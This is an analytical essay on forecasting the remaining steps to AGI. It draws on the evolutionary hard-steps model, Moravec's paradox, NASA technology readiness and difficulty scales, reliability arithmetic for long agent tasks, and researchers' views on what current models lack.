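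It also assumes that the steps come in a fixed order, and that each has a constant chance of success per unit of time once the previous step is complete. Under these assumptions, the chance of finishing everything in time is proportional to Tⁿ, so with three hard steps, doubling the time makes success eight times as likely. The formula gives only an average, and single cases vary widely, with a standard deviation that Hanson puts at 76% of the average or more.

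A defender of Moravec could answer that he had in mind improvements that accumulate. In Hanson's lock-picking model, failure today hardly affects the chance of success tomorrow, so no progress builds up during a long wait. But if eyes and limbs improved gradually over hundreds of millions of years, the time is some evidence of how much they improved, and an engineer has to match the result somehow. Elapsed time is therefore better evidence about gradual improvement than about steps that depended on luck, though the dates alone don't show which of these took up a given period of evolution.

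### When the history of AI resembles the locks

The hard-steps model of evolution mostly doesn't apply to AI research. It treats each step as a lock that someone tries to open by random guessing, with the same chance of success every year. Researchers learn from failed attempts, and their chance of success per year changes because their numbers and the power of their computers have grown enormously. The model also accounts for the fact that nobody would be here to record the failure if evolution had never produced observers on Earth. Failures in AI research don't remove the observers, and many people recorded what went wrong with expert systems.

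If a problem has stayed open for decades, that is some evidence that it is hard. If researchers had a 10% chance of solving it each year, the chance that it would still be open after forty years would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. So if it is still open, their yearly chance was probably lower than 10%. The evidence is weaker if computers were too slow for any method to work during the first thirty years, because those years hardly count as attempts.

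AI does come close to the lock example when projects have a deadline and we hear only about the ones that met it. If many three-year research programmes were run, half on problems that would take 30 years on average and half on problems that would take 300, about 10% of the first group and 1% of the second would succeed. But in both groups the successes would come after about a year and a half on average, so a reader could not tell from the dates which problems were harder.

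The history of a leading AI company is subject to some of the same selection effect. A company that runs out of money before its risky research succeeds doesn't become a leader, and few people study its work. So the insights behind GPT-4 and o3 weren't necessarily easy just because they came within a few years of each other. They may have been, but we would expect to see fast progress in the successful cases either way.

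### How many hard steps fit into Earth's history

Carter developed the model to explain why people appeared on Earth roughly halfway through the Sun's main lifetime. He saw no reason for the pace of evolution to be related to how long a star burns, so it would be a surprising coincidence if intelligence normally took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it normally evolved much faster, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet. Carter therefore favored the third possibility, that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than any star lasts. It would then never appear on nearly all planets, and observers would exist only on the few where it did.

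The number of hard steps can then be estimated from the time left over, because this has the same average length as a hard step. Hanson and colleagues estimate that Earth can support complex life for about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives about 3.9 hard steps. Using instead the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear once Earth was habitable gives 12.5. Their middle estimate is at least 6. Watson (2008) had a best guess of four, and Carter, who thought life on Earth would last as long as the Sun, proposed only one or two. These estimates agree about as well as one could hope, since they rest on few durations and each duration could vary widely.

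The model is better at ruling out large numbers of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom report a calculation by Hanson that, with seven hard steps, 21% of the Earth-like planets on which intelligence evolved would have evolved it as early as Earth did. With twenty hard steps, about 1% would have, and with a hundred, less than one in a billion. Evolution on Earth therefore can't have depended on hundreds of separate lucky events spread over its history. If it depended on only a few, ordinary evolution produced the rest, and engineers should have less reason to expect those parts to be hard.

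Shulman and Bostrom also use the model to conclude that there has probably been at most one hard step since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, about 6 million years ago. Hard steps are normally scattered over billions of years, and 6 million years is only about 0.13% of Earth's history. If human intelligence was the last of seven hard steps, the chance that any of the other six also happened within those 6 million years is under 1%.

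This gives Brooks's conclusion some support, because it makes it unlikely that apes and mathematicians were separated by a dozen breakthroughs, each of which an engineer would have to repeat. But a single breakthrough may be enough to make the problem hard. The model puts no limit on how hard the last step was, and the short interval is misleading if other animals could have taken the same step earlier. Someone who started a stopwatch a minute before the five-dial lock opened would wrongly think the lock was easy. Perhaps every large-brained animal of the last few hundred million years had a tiny chance of beginning to evolve human intelligence, and the ancestors of humans happened to be the ones that did.

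### What octopuses, crows and elephants rule out

Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both used evolution to argue for optimism about AI in general. They reason that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers, who can plan, should be able to do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom object that this assumes human intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve. They imagine a universe in which it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. People on such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved often. We therefore can't infer from our existence alone which kind of universe we are in.

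Other animals are better evidence, because observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own line but won't necessarily find it in others. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have large nervous systems and good memories, and can use tools. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the great apes in tool use, empathy and sense of number.

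Biologists call this convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in several lineages. If getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain required extraordinary luck, it would be very strange for it to have happened several times on one planet. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count these animals as evidence against any extremely hard step in between. The reasoning is the same as in the two-world calculation about Altman's finished steps, except that here there are no forgotten failures to make the successes look more impressive. The repeat appearances count as evidence because observers could have existed without them.

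The evidence leaves three possibilities open, which Shulman lists in a set of slides on the subject. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus, or that may be a hard step. It is also possible that the worm-like ancestor these animals share already had an unusually good kind of brain, one that could be extended in many directions, and that the unlikely step came before it.

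Shulman and Bostrom give reasons to take the last possibility seriously. Nervous systems evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to produce. An obscure feature of the common ancestor could also have made later intelligence possible without having much effect at the time. Eyes are a precedent, since human, octopus and fly eyes look very different but use the same family of proteins and some of the same controlling genes, which the common ancestor already had. The brains of crows and octopuses may also work in ways that, like the methods of chess programs, can't be extended to human abilities.

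Shulman and Bostrom argue that humans could be the only species on Earth with human-level intelligence even if it were easy to reach from a crow's, because the first species to get there may prevent any others. Humans have driven many animals to extinction and are already the dominant tool-users, so a typical civilisation would be alone on its planet whether the step was hard or easy.

This evidence also reverses Moravec's ranking of perception as harder than reasoning, at least if "hard" means improbable. Perception, movement, learning and tool use evolved repeatedly, with eyes alone perhaps evolving about 40 times, while human-level reasoning evolved once. Moravec could still be right that perception takes an enormous amount of gradual improvement, which would make it slow and expensive to build but fairly certain to succeed. Reasoning might then be quick to build for anyone with the right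 idea, but nobody could say whether anyone was likely to have that idea.

How much weight this evidence deserves depends partly on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom's analysis of animals uses the Self-Sampling Assumption, which says that people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of some kind. A rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, also favours theories on which more observers like us exist. There would be vastly more of them if intelligence evolved easily, so anyone who accepts this principle should be almost certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, and would hardly need evidence from animals such as octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The principle also implies that anyone who initially gives any chance at all to there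 being infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it.

Even a step that evolution completes reliably may take too much computation to copy. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the nervous systems of all the animals of the last billion years within a single year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time could do 10¹⁶. A century of growth in computing power at the rate they assumed would reach about the bottom of that range. Engineers could need far less computation, because much of natural selection went into traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

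### Steps that waited for the right conditions

An evolutionary step can take a long time because the environment doesn't yet allow it, not only because of bad luck or slow improvement. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that the steps towards humans happened when they did because Earth had only just become suitable for them. If so, none of the steps has to be improbable.

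Mills and colleagues begin with the five candidates that earlier writers proposed most often: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These came 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gaps were only two to three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that this spacing appears to support the hard-steps model. The gaps are more regular than expected from Hanson's calculations, but five events are weak evidence, especially since writers had begun choosing candidates partly for their even spacing.

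The main reason for thinking that these steps were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that the evidence of other occurrences may have disappeared. Plants and algae, for example, descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long regarded this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognised what had happened.

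The other explanation is that the first success prevented later ones. Once cyanobacteria were producing oxygen efficiently, they would have outcompeted any newcomer with a less efficient version of the same chemistry. Living things also added oxygen to the atmosphere, and today's level would destroy the conditions under which life began. The origin of life could therefore have been quite likely, even though it has no chance of happening again.

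Mills and colleagues argue that likely steps could still have taken four billion years, mainly because of a lack of oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none for about the first half of Earth's history. People need at least 53–59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or roughly 9% of Earth's history. Open fires, and the industry that depends on them, need about 88%. This history offers a geological reason for our late arrival, which Carter had found hard to explain.

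On this account, the dates in Brooks's timeline reflect the chemistry of the oceans and the air more than the difficulty of designing a brain. Hanson recognized part of the problem in 1998, when he noted that the first large fossils of complex cells appear at about the time the atmosphere filled with oxygen, which could happen only after iron in the ocean had rusted. He concluded that a hard step probably didn't happen at that moment, although one might have happened earlier in populations too small to leave fossils.

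Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative works only if the rise of oxygen was likely. If it wasn't, there were still improbable steps, but in geology rather than biology. They suggest looking for signs of life in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. Telescopes should rarely find them if the origin of life was a hard step. If life is common but oxygen-rich atmospheres are rare, that would suggest the hard step was photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen.

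Computer vision is a good example of a step in AI that was delayed by a lack of suitable hardware. It was long a standard illustration of Moravec's paradox, until programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects in about 2012. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas behind this in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. They lacked graphics processors, chips designed for video games that turned out to suit neural networks. The length of the delay is therefore a poor measure of how difficult vision was, because it mostly reflects how long suitable chips took to come into use.

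If a step needs a lucky idea, thirty years without a solution is little guide to whether one will come next year. If it needs more computing power, it may be solved soon after that power becomes available, along with several other steps. For lasting memory, the two cases would look the same from outside, because models would score zero for years in both.

### Testing the criterion on AI

Researchers could test directly whether evolutionarily old abilities are harder for AI than recent ones, but Narayanan argues that nobody has done so. A proper test would rate how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then compare the ratings. He suspects that Moravec's paradox looks true because AI researchers discuss only some of the tasks.

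Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as telling how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses, and nobody writes papers about them. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading an undeciphered ancient script, and serious researchers tend to avoid them. The interesting tasks are the remaining ones, on which people and computers differ. Suppose that out of 400 tasks, 100 are easy for both, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people and 100 are easy only for AI. Across all 400, a task's difficulty for people is unrelated to its difficulty for AI. But if we leave out the 200 tasks on which they agree, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa, which is the pattern Moravec's paradox describes.

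This is a strong objection to the paradox as a general law. It is a weaker objection to using the criterion to rank the steps towards AGI, because those steps come from a definition of AGI, which doesn't include predicting share prices or playing noughts and crosses. GPT-5's scores on the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues fit the criterion. It did best in mathematics, reading and writing, which are very recent in evolutionary terms. It failed at lasting memory, which is part of learning from experience, an ancient ability. Mills and colleagues mention that even animals with a simple nerve net and no true brain can learn. Models also still had trouble counting the objects in a picture in early 2026, which fits the criterion too.

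Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. When Moravec wrote that reasoning was easy for computers, he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planning system that could work out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well in small worlds with fixed rules but failed almost everywhere else, because reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which is supposed to be easy for people and hard for computers. Abstract reasoning may therefore not be a skill that can be built without the much older abilities beneath it. Moravec himself thought that human reasoning worked only because of those abilities, so it is odd that he expected a machine to reason well without them.

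Narayanan suggests that it matters more whether a system can quickly find out if it was right. A chess program can play millions of games and learn each result immediately, but a program that writes millions of legal arguments can't get reliable verdicts on them. Fast feedback explains the success in mathematics just as well as Moravec's criterion does, since a computer can check many mathematical answers.

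The two explanations give different predictions for old abilities with good feedback and recent abilities without it. Object recognition is ancient, but AI improved at it dramatically, and researchers could tell a program at once whether it had labelled a photograph correctly. Legal argument is recent, yet in January 2026 Narayanan still counted open-ended work in law and scientific research as very much unsolved. Both cases fit the feedback explanation better than the evolutionary one. But they are only two cases, and Narayanan criticises others for choosing a few convenient examples.

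Robotics is harder to use as evidence because both explanations fit it: movement evolved long ago, and robots also get feedback slowly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution already had a realistic physical world to work in, while engineers must either simulate one, which takes a great deal of computation, or build robots that can move only as fast as physics allows. They think repeating important stages of evolution with full-sized robots might take millions of years. A robot that learns to load a dishwasher by trial and error faces a small version of the same problem, since each attempt takes minutes and may break a plate.

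The reason robotics has lagged therefore matters more than the lag itself. If robots mainly lack quick feedback, a sufficiently good simulation could let them practise as fast as a chess program, and progress might come as suddenly as it did in computer vision. If Moravec is right that movement depends on a vast store of gradual improvements, faster practice would help, but robots would still have a great deal to learn. Narayanan considers it false comfort to assume that jobs are safe because robotics is hard. He adds that he could be wrong about reasoning too, and that a breakthrough there could also come tomorrow.

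## Engineering scales for the work that remains

Engineers who plan spacecraft and weapons have to judge unfinished work before they get a budget. NASA rates each part of a planned system by the tests it has passed, and uses a separate scale for how hard the remaining work will be. Separating the two ratings is useful for AI too, because people often take an impressive demonstration as evidence that little work is left.

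### Technology readiness levels

NASA first described technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the 1980s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) presents them as a way to judge a technology's maturity and to compare different kinds of technology. The table below shortens the nine definitions reprinted in *It's All Rocket Science* (Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley, 2012). Its last column gives the median time to reach the next level, as implied by the fitted values of a statistical model that Kyle Coughlin published in ICEAA's *Journal of Cost Analysis and Parametrics* (2026). He fitted the model to 10,490 completed NASA projects.

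| Level | What the developers have done | Median time to next level (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles | 125 |
| 2 | Worked out a concept or application | 234 |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the concept can work | 151 |
| 4 | Made a component work in the laboratory | 210 |
| 5 | Made a component work in a relevant environment | 258 |
| 6 | Made a prototype system work in a relevant environment | 144 |
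| 7 | Made a prototype system work in space | 343 |
| 8 | Finished the system and qualified it through tests | 71 |
| 9 | Used the finished system on successful missions | |

NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's engineering handbook, defines a technology readiness level (TRL) as a description of "performance history". A system takes the level of its lowest part, so one component at level 2 puts the whole spacecraft at level 2. If all the parts work but nobody has joined them, the whole gets a lower level than the parts. If engineers move a proven part into a new design or environment, it drops from level 9 to level 5, at least until they show that the new conditions are close to the old ones. By that rule, a language model that answers shoppers' questions well would drop to about level 5 when a hospital installed it to answer patients.

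Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, point out that the scale has no consistent unit and that the size of a step varies from one technology to another, so a technology at level 6 isn't necessarily two-thirds of the way to level 9. Kamp and Malalla (2019), in *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, add that a level doesn't by itself show how hard the next one will be to reach. The times in the table support both points. The slowest move is from level 7 to level 8 and the quickest is from level 8 to level 9, although fewer than 1,000 data points cover levels 7 to 9.

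The times also vary widely between projects. In Coughlin's model, a project has a 41% chance of getting from level 2 to level 5 within two years, but needs 8.5 years for a 90% chance. Like the lock-picking times in Hanson's example, these figures come only from successes. Another 854 projects stalled or were cancelled, and the model allows for them by multiplying every probability by 0.924, whether the project starts from a basic principle or a working prototype. The model can therefore help show which steps are slow, but not which steps projects are most likely to fail at.

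### Two scales for the difficulty ahead

Mankins saw this gap and proposed a second scale to go with the first. Mankins (1998), in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty (R&D3)*, gives each of five levels a chance of success in a "normal" research effort. The objectives include reliability and cost as well as performance. His examples include rocket engines:

| Level | Chance of success | Example | Approaches to pursue |
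|---|---|---|---|
| I | 99% | An engine with twice the thrust of an existing one | One |
| II | 90% | An engine that can fire a few times, where existing ones work once | Probably one, begun early enough to switch |
| III | 80% | An engine that can fire tens of times | At least two |
| IV | 50% | An air-breathing engine that can fire hundreds of times | Several, begun early enough to change the whole concept |
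| V | 10–20% | Anything that needs a breakthrough in physics or chemistry | Basic research first |

The advice in the last column fits the percentages if they apply to a single approach and the approaches fail independently. At level III, two approaches give a 96% chance that at least one succeeds. Getting above 95% takes five approaches at level IV and at least fourteen at level V. Few managers could pay for fourteen, and Mankins thinks level V requires basic research before anyone can settle on a workable design.

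*Using the Advancement Degree of Difficulty (AD2)* (Bilbro, 2008) measures difficulty by whether the developers have done similar work before. Its nine levels run from an existing product that needs almost no changes (0% risk) to work outside all existing experience (90% risk). At level 5, the work is new but the developers can compare it with past work in every critical area, and the risk is 40%. Assessors choose a level by answering questions about design, manufacturing, software, testing and operations. These questions are more about whether the team has the people, skills, tools and facilities it needs than about the technology itself. NASA now uses Bilbro's scale as the second half of its assessments, after the readiness level.

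A step can therefore be a 3 for one organisation and an 8 for another. This makes sense for a single project, but it complicates any claim about which remaining step towards AGI is hardest, since the hardest step could differ between a leading AI company and a university department.

Mankins and Bilbro roughly agree about steps that need a breakthrough. They differ more in the middle of their scales, where Mankins gives work that needs two approaches an 80% chance of success and Bilbro gives it a 40% or 50% risk. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because Bilbro's risk is the chance of an adverse event, which need not make the project fail. Neither reports checking his percentages against actual projects, so they are better treated as a consistent way to record opinions than as measured frequencies.

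### Whether the ratings predict delay and cost

Readiness levels have a track record. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, reviews the military's most expensive weapon programmes every year. Its 2007 report, *Defense Acquisitions*, covers 62 systems. Costs grew by 32.3% in programmes that began development with immature technologies and by 2.6% in those that began with mature ones. Only 16% of the systems had fully mature technologies when development began, which is about ten if the share applies to all 62, so the 2.6% figure may rest on very few programmes. Those programmes may also have had better managers. The same report criticises the Department of Defense for moving key staff too often and relying on contractors for management.

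A later GAO analysis of 17 programmes found significantly lower cost and schedule growth in those that had followed at least one of three practices. One practice was to demonstrate every critical technology in nearly its final form before development began.

For spacecraft, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, compared the planned and actual durations of 28 NASA programmes. Programmes that started at level 4 overran their schedules by 78% on average. The figure was 57% at level 5, about 20% at levels 6 and 7, and 7% at level 8. Their fitted curve is

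average overrun = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

so each extra level cuts the expected overrun by about 43%. The curve fits well, but it fits five averages, each based on about six programmes. The worst overruns were around two and a half times the average. At every level, including level 4, at least one programme finished almost on time.

These punctual programmes surprised Dubos and colleagues, who suggest that the planners had allowed plenty of spare time. If so, the study measures how accurate the schedules were, not how hard the work was. An overrun is the gap between the plan and the result, so an easy project with a careless schedule can overrun more than a very hard project with a realistic one. The same is true of GAO's cost growth. The evidence supports the claim that people underestimate immature technology, and that the less mature it is, the more they underestimate it. Anyone who gives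 a date for AGI should expect to underestimate the time needed for any step that nobody has yet demonstrated.

Managers know this but still promise early dates. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers a fast-track route on which programmes should finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies. Of the eight programmes now on the route, seven still have technologies that need further development.

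A project can also have mature technology without having a finished product. Of the 48 weapon programmes that Kamp and Malalla studied, about 54% reached GAO's standard for mature technology and 41% its standard for mature design, but only 7% reached its standard for mature production.

### Readiness levels for AI

It isn't clear that any of these figures apply to AI. Crépin and colleagues compared development times in aerospace and nuclear technologies and concluded that the two were very similar. But the researchers tried 33 ways of converting the nuclear ratings into readiness levels and judged them by how well the resulting times matched NASA's, which made a match easier to find. Both fields also depend on building and testing hardware, whereas an AI company can give millions of people a new model overnight.

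Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2021) applied the scale to AI in *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels*. A technology such as machine translation or virtual assistants has no single level, because a narrow version may be in everyday use while a general one is still a research project. They therefore rated several versions of each and plotted readiness against generality. Narrow systems reached the top levels, but more general ones had not yet reached high levels.

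That was a fair description in 2021. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and an assistant that could talk about almost anything soon became a mass-market product. Anyone who took a low readiness level to mean a long wait would have been badly wrong about conversational assistants, though not about household robots.

In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2022), Lavin and colleagues adapted the scale for teams building a particular system. Their levels run from 0 to 9, and they expect projects to move backwards as well as forwards, for example when new data exposes a fault in an earlier design. These ratings track single projects and don't rank the field's unsolved problems, so later progress can't prove them right or wrong. That progress has changed where many projects start, because a company can now adapt a general model to a job for which it would once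 have trained its own. NASA's rule about reused parts then applies, so the company still has to test the model in its new setting.

### Rating continual learning

Suppose a company wants a model that learns a customer's business over a year and keeps what it has learned. Everyday products already let a model write notes and reread them later, which would be level 9. Researchers have made models update their weights from new experience, but mostly in the laboratory, which suggests level 3 or 4. A model that learns a job over a year without losing its older skills is perhaps at level 2. The rater has to decide whether rereading notes counts as learning, which can't be determined from the NASA definitions.

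The phrase "relevant environment" at level 5 is similarly hard to interpret. For a satellite part, the environment includes vacuum and radiation. For continual learning, it could be one helpful user for a week, or a million users, some of whom try to teach the model false information.

The ratings differ even more on Mankins's difficulty scale. Someone who thinks the added module that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested will be enough for lasting memory could choose level II or III, with an 80–90% chance of success. Someone who thinks lasting memory needs a new principle would choose level V, with a 10–20% chance. The two could agree on every test result so far, but if each multiplied the chances of all the remaining steps, this one choice would make their overall estimates differ by a factor of four to nine.

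### Reliability as a separate step

No readiness level includes a failure rate. A chat assistant with millions of users has reached level 9 in the sense that people use it successfully, but it may still fail too often for anyone to trust it alone with important work.

Long tasks make this worse. Suppose that a task takes 100 actions, that each depends on the ones before it, and that the agent gets each action right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per action it is 90%. A task of 1,000 actions needs 99.99% per action for the same 90%. What matters is the number of errors to expect over the whole task: with an average of one error, the agent succeeds 37% of the time, and with an average of a tenth of an error, 90%. (This is also why an agent's time horizon is much shorter at an 80% success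 rate than at 50%.)

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving cars, calls this kind of improvement a "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that each further nine takes about the same amount of work. He recalled getting through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla. At that pace, an agent that gets 99% of its actions right would need about three to five years to reach 99.99%.

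Each extra nine of reliability lets an agent do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, so Karpathy's rule is less discouraging than it sounds. But when one particular job must be done with almost no failures, the work continues long after the first good demonstration. Karpathy's estimate of the pace rests on his recollection of a single product. Software agents can practise faster than cars, and their mistakes often do less harm, so they could gain nines sooner.

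The usual reply to the 37% figure is that people also make mistakes in long tasks, but finish them because they notice the mistakes and correct them. If an agent catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, a 1% error rate per action leaves only 0.1% uncorrected, and its chance of completing 100 actions rises from 37% to 90%, even though it makes errors as often as before. If it can recognise every error and try again once, the chance is 99%, provided that the second attempt is independent of the first. If the second attempt fails half the time because the agent still misunderstands the same thing, the chance is only about 61%. Some errors, such as a payment to the wrong account, are hard to undo even when the agent notices them immediately.

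Researchers can measure how well this works for real agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the 2026 study by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues that found reliability improving more slowly than capability, uses twelve measures in four groups. The consistency measures compare repeated runs of the same task. The robustness measures test whether an agent copes with reworded instructions, changed conditions and tools that fail. The predictability measures compare an agent's confidence with its results, and the safety measures cover whether it breaks rules and how much harm its failures do. An average success rate doesn't show these differences. Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time need different treatment if one always fails on the same fifth of the tasks and the other fails at random.

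The random failures are easier to repair because another attempt may well succeed. This makes the inconsistency of many larger models less worrying. These models are also generally better at judging their own chances of success, so they are good candidates for checking their work and trying again. Retries do little harm when the agent is fixing a program in a test environment. They are much less useful in a job where the first mistake does the damage, and there Karpathy's slow march may be the only way forward.

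## What experts say is missing, and how well they have ranked it

Rating lasting memory as a level II or a level V problem is a matter of judgement, and the people with the most experience disagree. Several leading researchers have listed what they think today's systems lack. Their lists overlap a good deal, but the researchers differ on whether the missing steps need new ideas.

### The current lists

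Demis Hassabis listed what is missing in an April 2026 interview released by the start-up investor Y Combinator (*Demis Hassabis*). He said continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory and greater consistency are unsolved, and that AGI would probably need all of them. He is confident that current methods will be part of the final system, and puts the chance that they will get there with only incremental innovation at about 50%. Otherwise, he thinks one or two big ideas are still missing.

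Hassabis went into most detail on memory. Developers use long inputs in place of lasting memory, and these have to fit into a model's context window. A window of a million tokens (the small pieces a model divides its input into) is huge for text, but he says it holds only about twenty minutes of live video. A larger window would help only partly, because the model would still have to find the relevant item in everything it has stored. The brain seems to manage this by replaying important episodes during sleep and fitting them into existing knowledge.

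His case for consistency is simpler. In a talk in Delhi in February 2026, he said that models win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can fail at elementary mathematics if someone words the question in a certain way (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*). Human experts don't usually fail at the easy problems in their own field.

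Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks far more is missing. In October 2026 he estimated that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His best argument is what he and Javed call the "big world hypothesis". The hypothesis is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it is always approximate, and the agent has to keep correcting it. A model that stops learning at release will therefore fall behind, however much its developers taught it.

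"A quarter" is an impression rather than a measurement, and it leaves open how hard the other three quarters would be. Sutton is optimistic about catastrophic forgetting, the well-known tendency of networks to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new. He considers it "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backpropagation. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and reports that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn if they train on one new task after another, and that regularly resetting a few little-used units prevents this. But the networks tested were tiny compared with a language model, and preserving the ability to learn new things is different from retaining old knowledge.

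Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants systems that model the physical world. He has often said that language models lack four things: an understanding of that world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. Part of his case is a calculation about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That makes more than 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model, which nobody could read in a thousand lifetimes. If a child learns so much from sight, he argues, text alone can't be enough. (Most of what the eye sees repeats what it saw a moment before, so the bytes aren't equivalent. LeCun replies that this kind of repetition is what makes it possible to learn without a teacher.)

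Hassabis agrees with part of this. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he told Kantrowitz (2026) that a system needs a model of the world to plan over long periods, and that video generators are a step towards one. But he rejects LeCun's view that large language models are a dead end. He thinks the only open question is whether today's kind of large model is a key component of AGI or the only component.

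Among the heads of the leading AI companies, Dario Amodei comes closest to saying that known methods will suffice. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that continual learning might not be a barrier at all. The strongest argument for his position is that broad training has already produced many abilities that nobody designed separately. Early language models learned from narrow collections of text and generalised badly, and later ones did much better after training on a large part of the internet. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as developers apply it to more kinds of task. A model with that much general knowledge might not need months to learn a job if it could read all the relevant documents in its context window. This seems plausible for work that leaves a written record, but less so for jobs that people learn by watching and listening,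 where the twenty-minute limit on video becomes a problem.

The table also includes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people.

| Who | Steps named as missing | Are new ideas needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis (April 2026) | Continual learning, memory, long-term reasoning, consistency | About 50-50; one or two at most |
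| Sutton (October 2026) | Continual learning from the agent's own experience | Yes, for most of intelligence |
| LeCun | Models of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning, planning | Yes, including a different basic design |
| Sutskever (November 2025) | Generalising well from few examples | Yes |
| Amodei (February 2026) | Continual learning, though perhaps not essential | Probably not |

Learning or remembering after release comes up in four of the five rows. This is weaker support than four independent opinions would be, because these people read the same papers and answer one another in interviews. They also mean different things by it. Hassabis wants to add continual learning to an existing large model, whereas Sutton thinks the whole system should work by learning from experience. If an added memory module succeeded, Hassabis could consider the step complete, but Sutton could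 reasonably disagree.

Amodei told Patel there was a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two, which means by early 2027 or early 2028. In October 2026 Tom's Guide still described models as unable to update their underlying knowledge from new experience, so the forecast is unresolved. It may be hard to settle even after those dates, because Amodei and Sutton might disagree about whether rereading notes counts as learning.

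### How Hassabis's date moved

Hassabis's forecast for AGI moved several years later during 2025 and then came back to where it had been. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was probably three to five years away, which meant 2028 to 2030. In December 2025 he said five to ten years, then about 2030, then 2028 or 2029. Without the January forecast, the dates seem to get steadily closer.

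| When he spoke | Forecast | Years implied | Steps he named as missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3–5 years | 2028–2030 | Reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency, inventing hypotheses |
| January 2026 | 5–10 years | 2031–2036 | Continual learning, memory, efficient use of context, long-term reasoning and planning |
| February 2026 | 5–8 years | 2031–2034 | Continual learning, long-term planning, consistency, creativity |
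| April 2026 | About 2030 | 2030 | Continual learning, memory, long-term reasoning, consistency |
| October 2026 | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 | |

The February figure comes from the Delhi talk, which Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) also covered. The October figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* profile, which Mint carried as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The profile gives Hassabis's forecast from earlier in the year as three to five years and omits the longer ones from January and February. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier dates.

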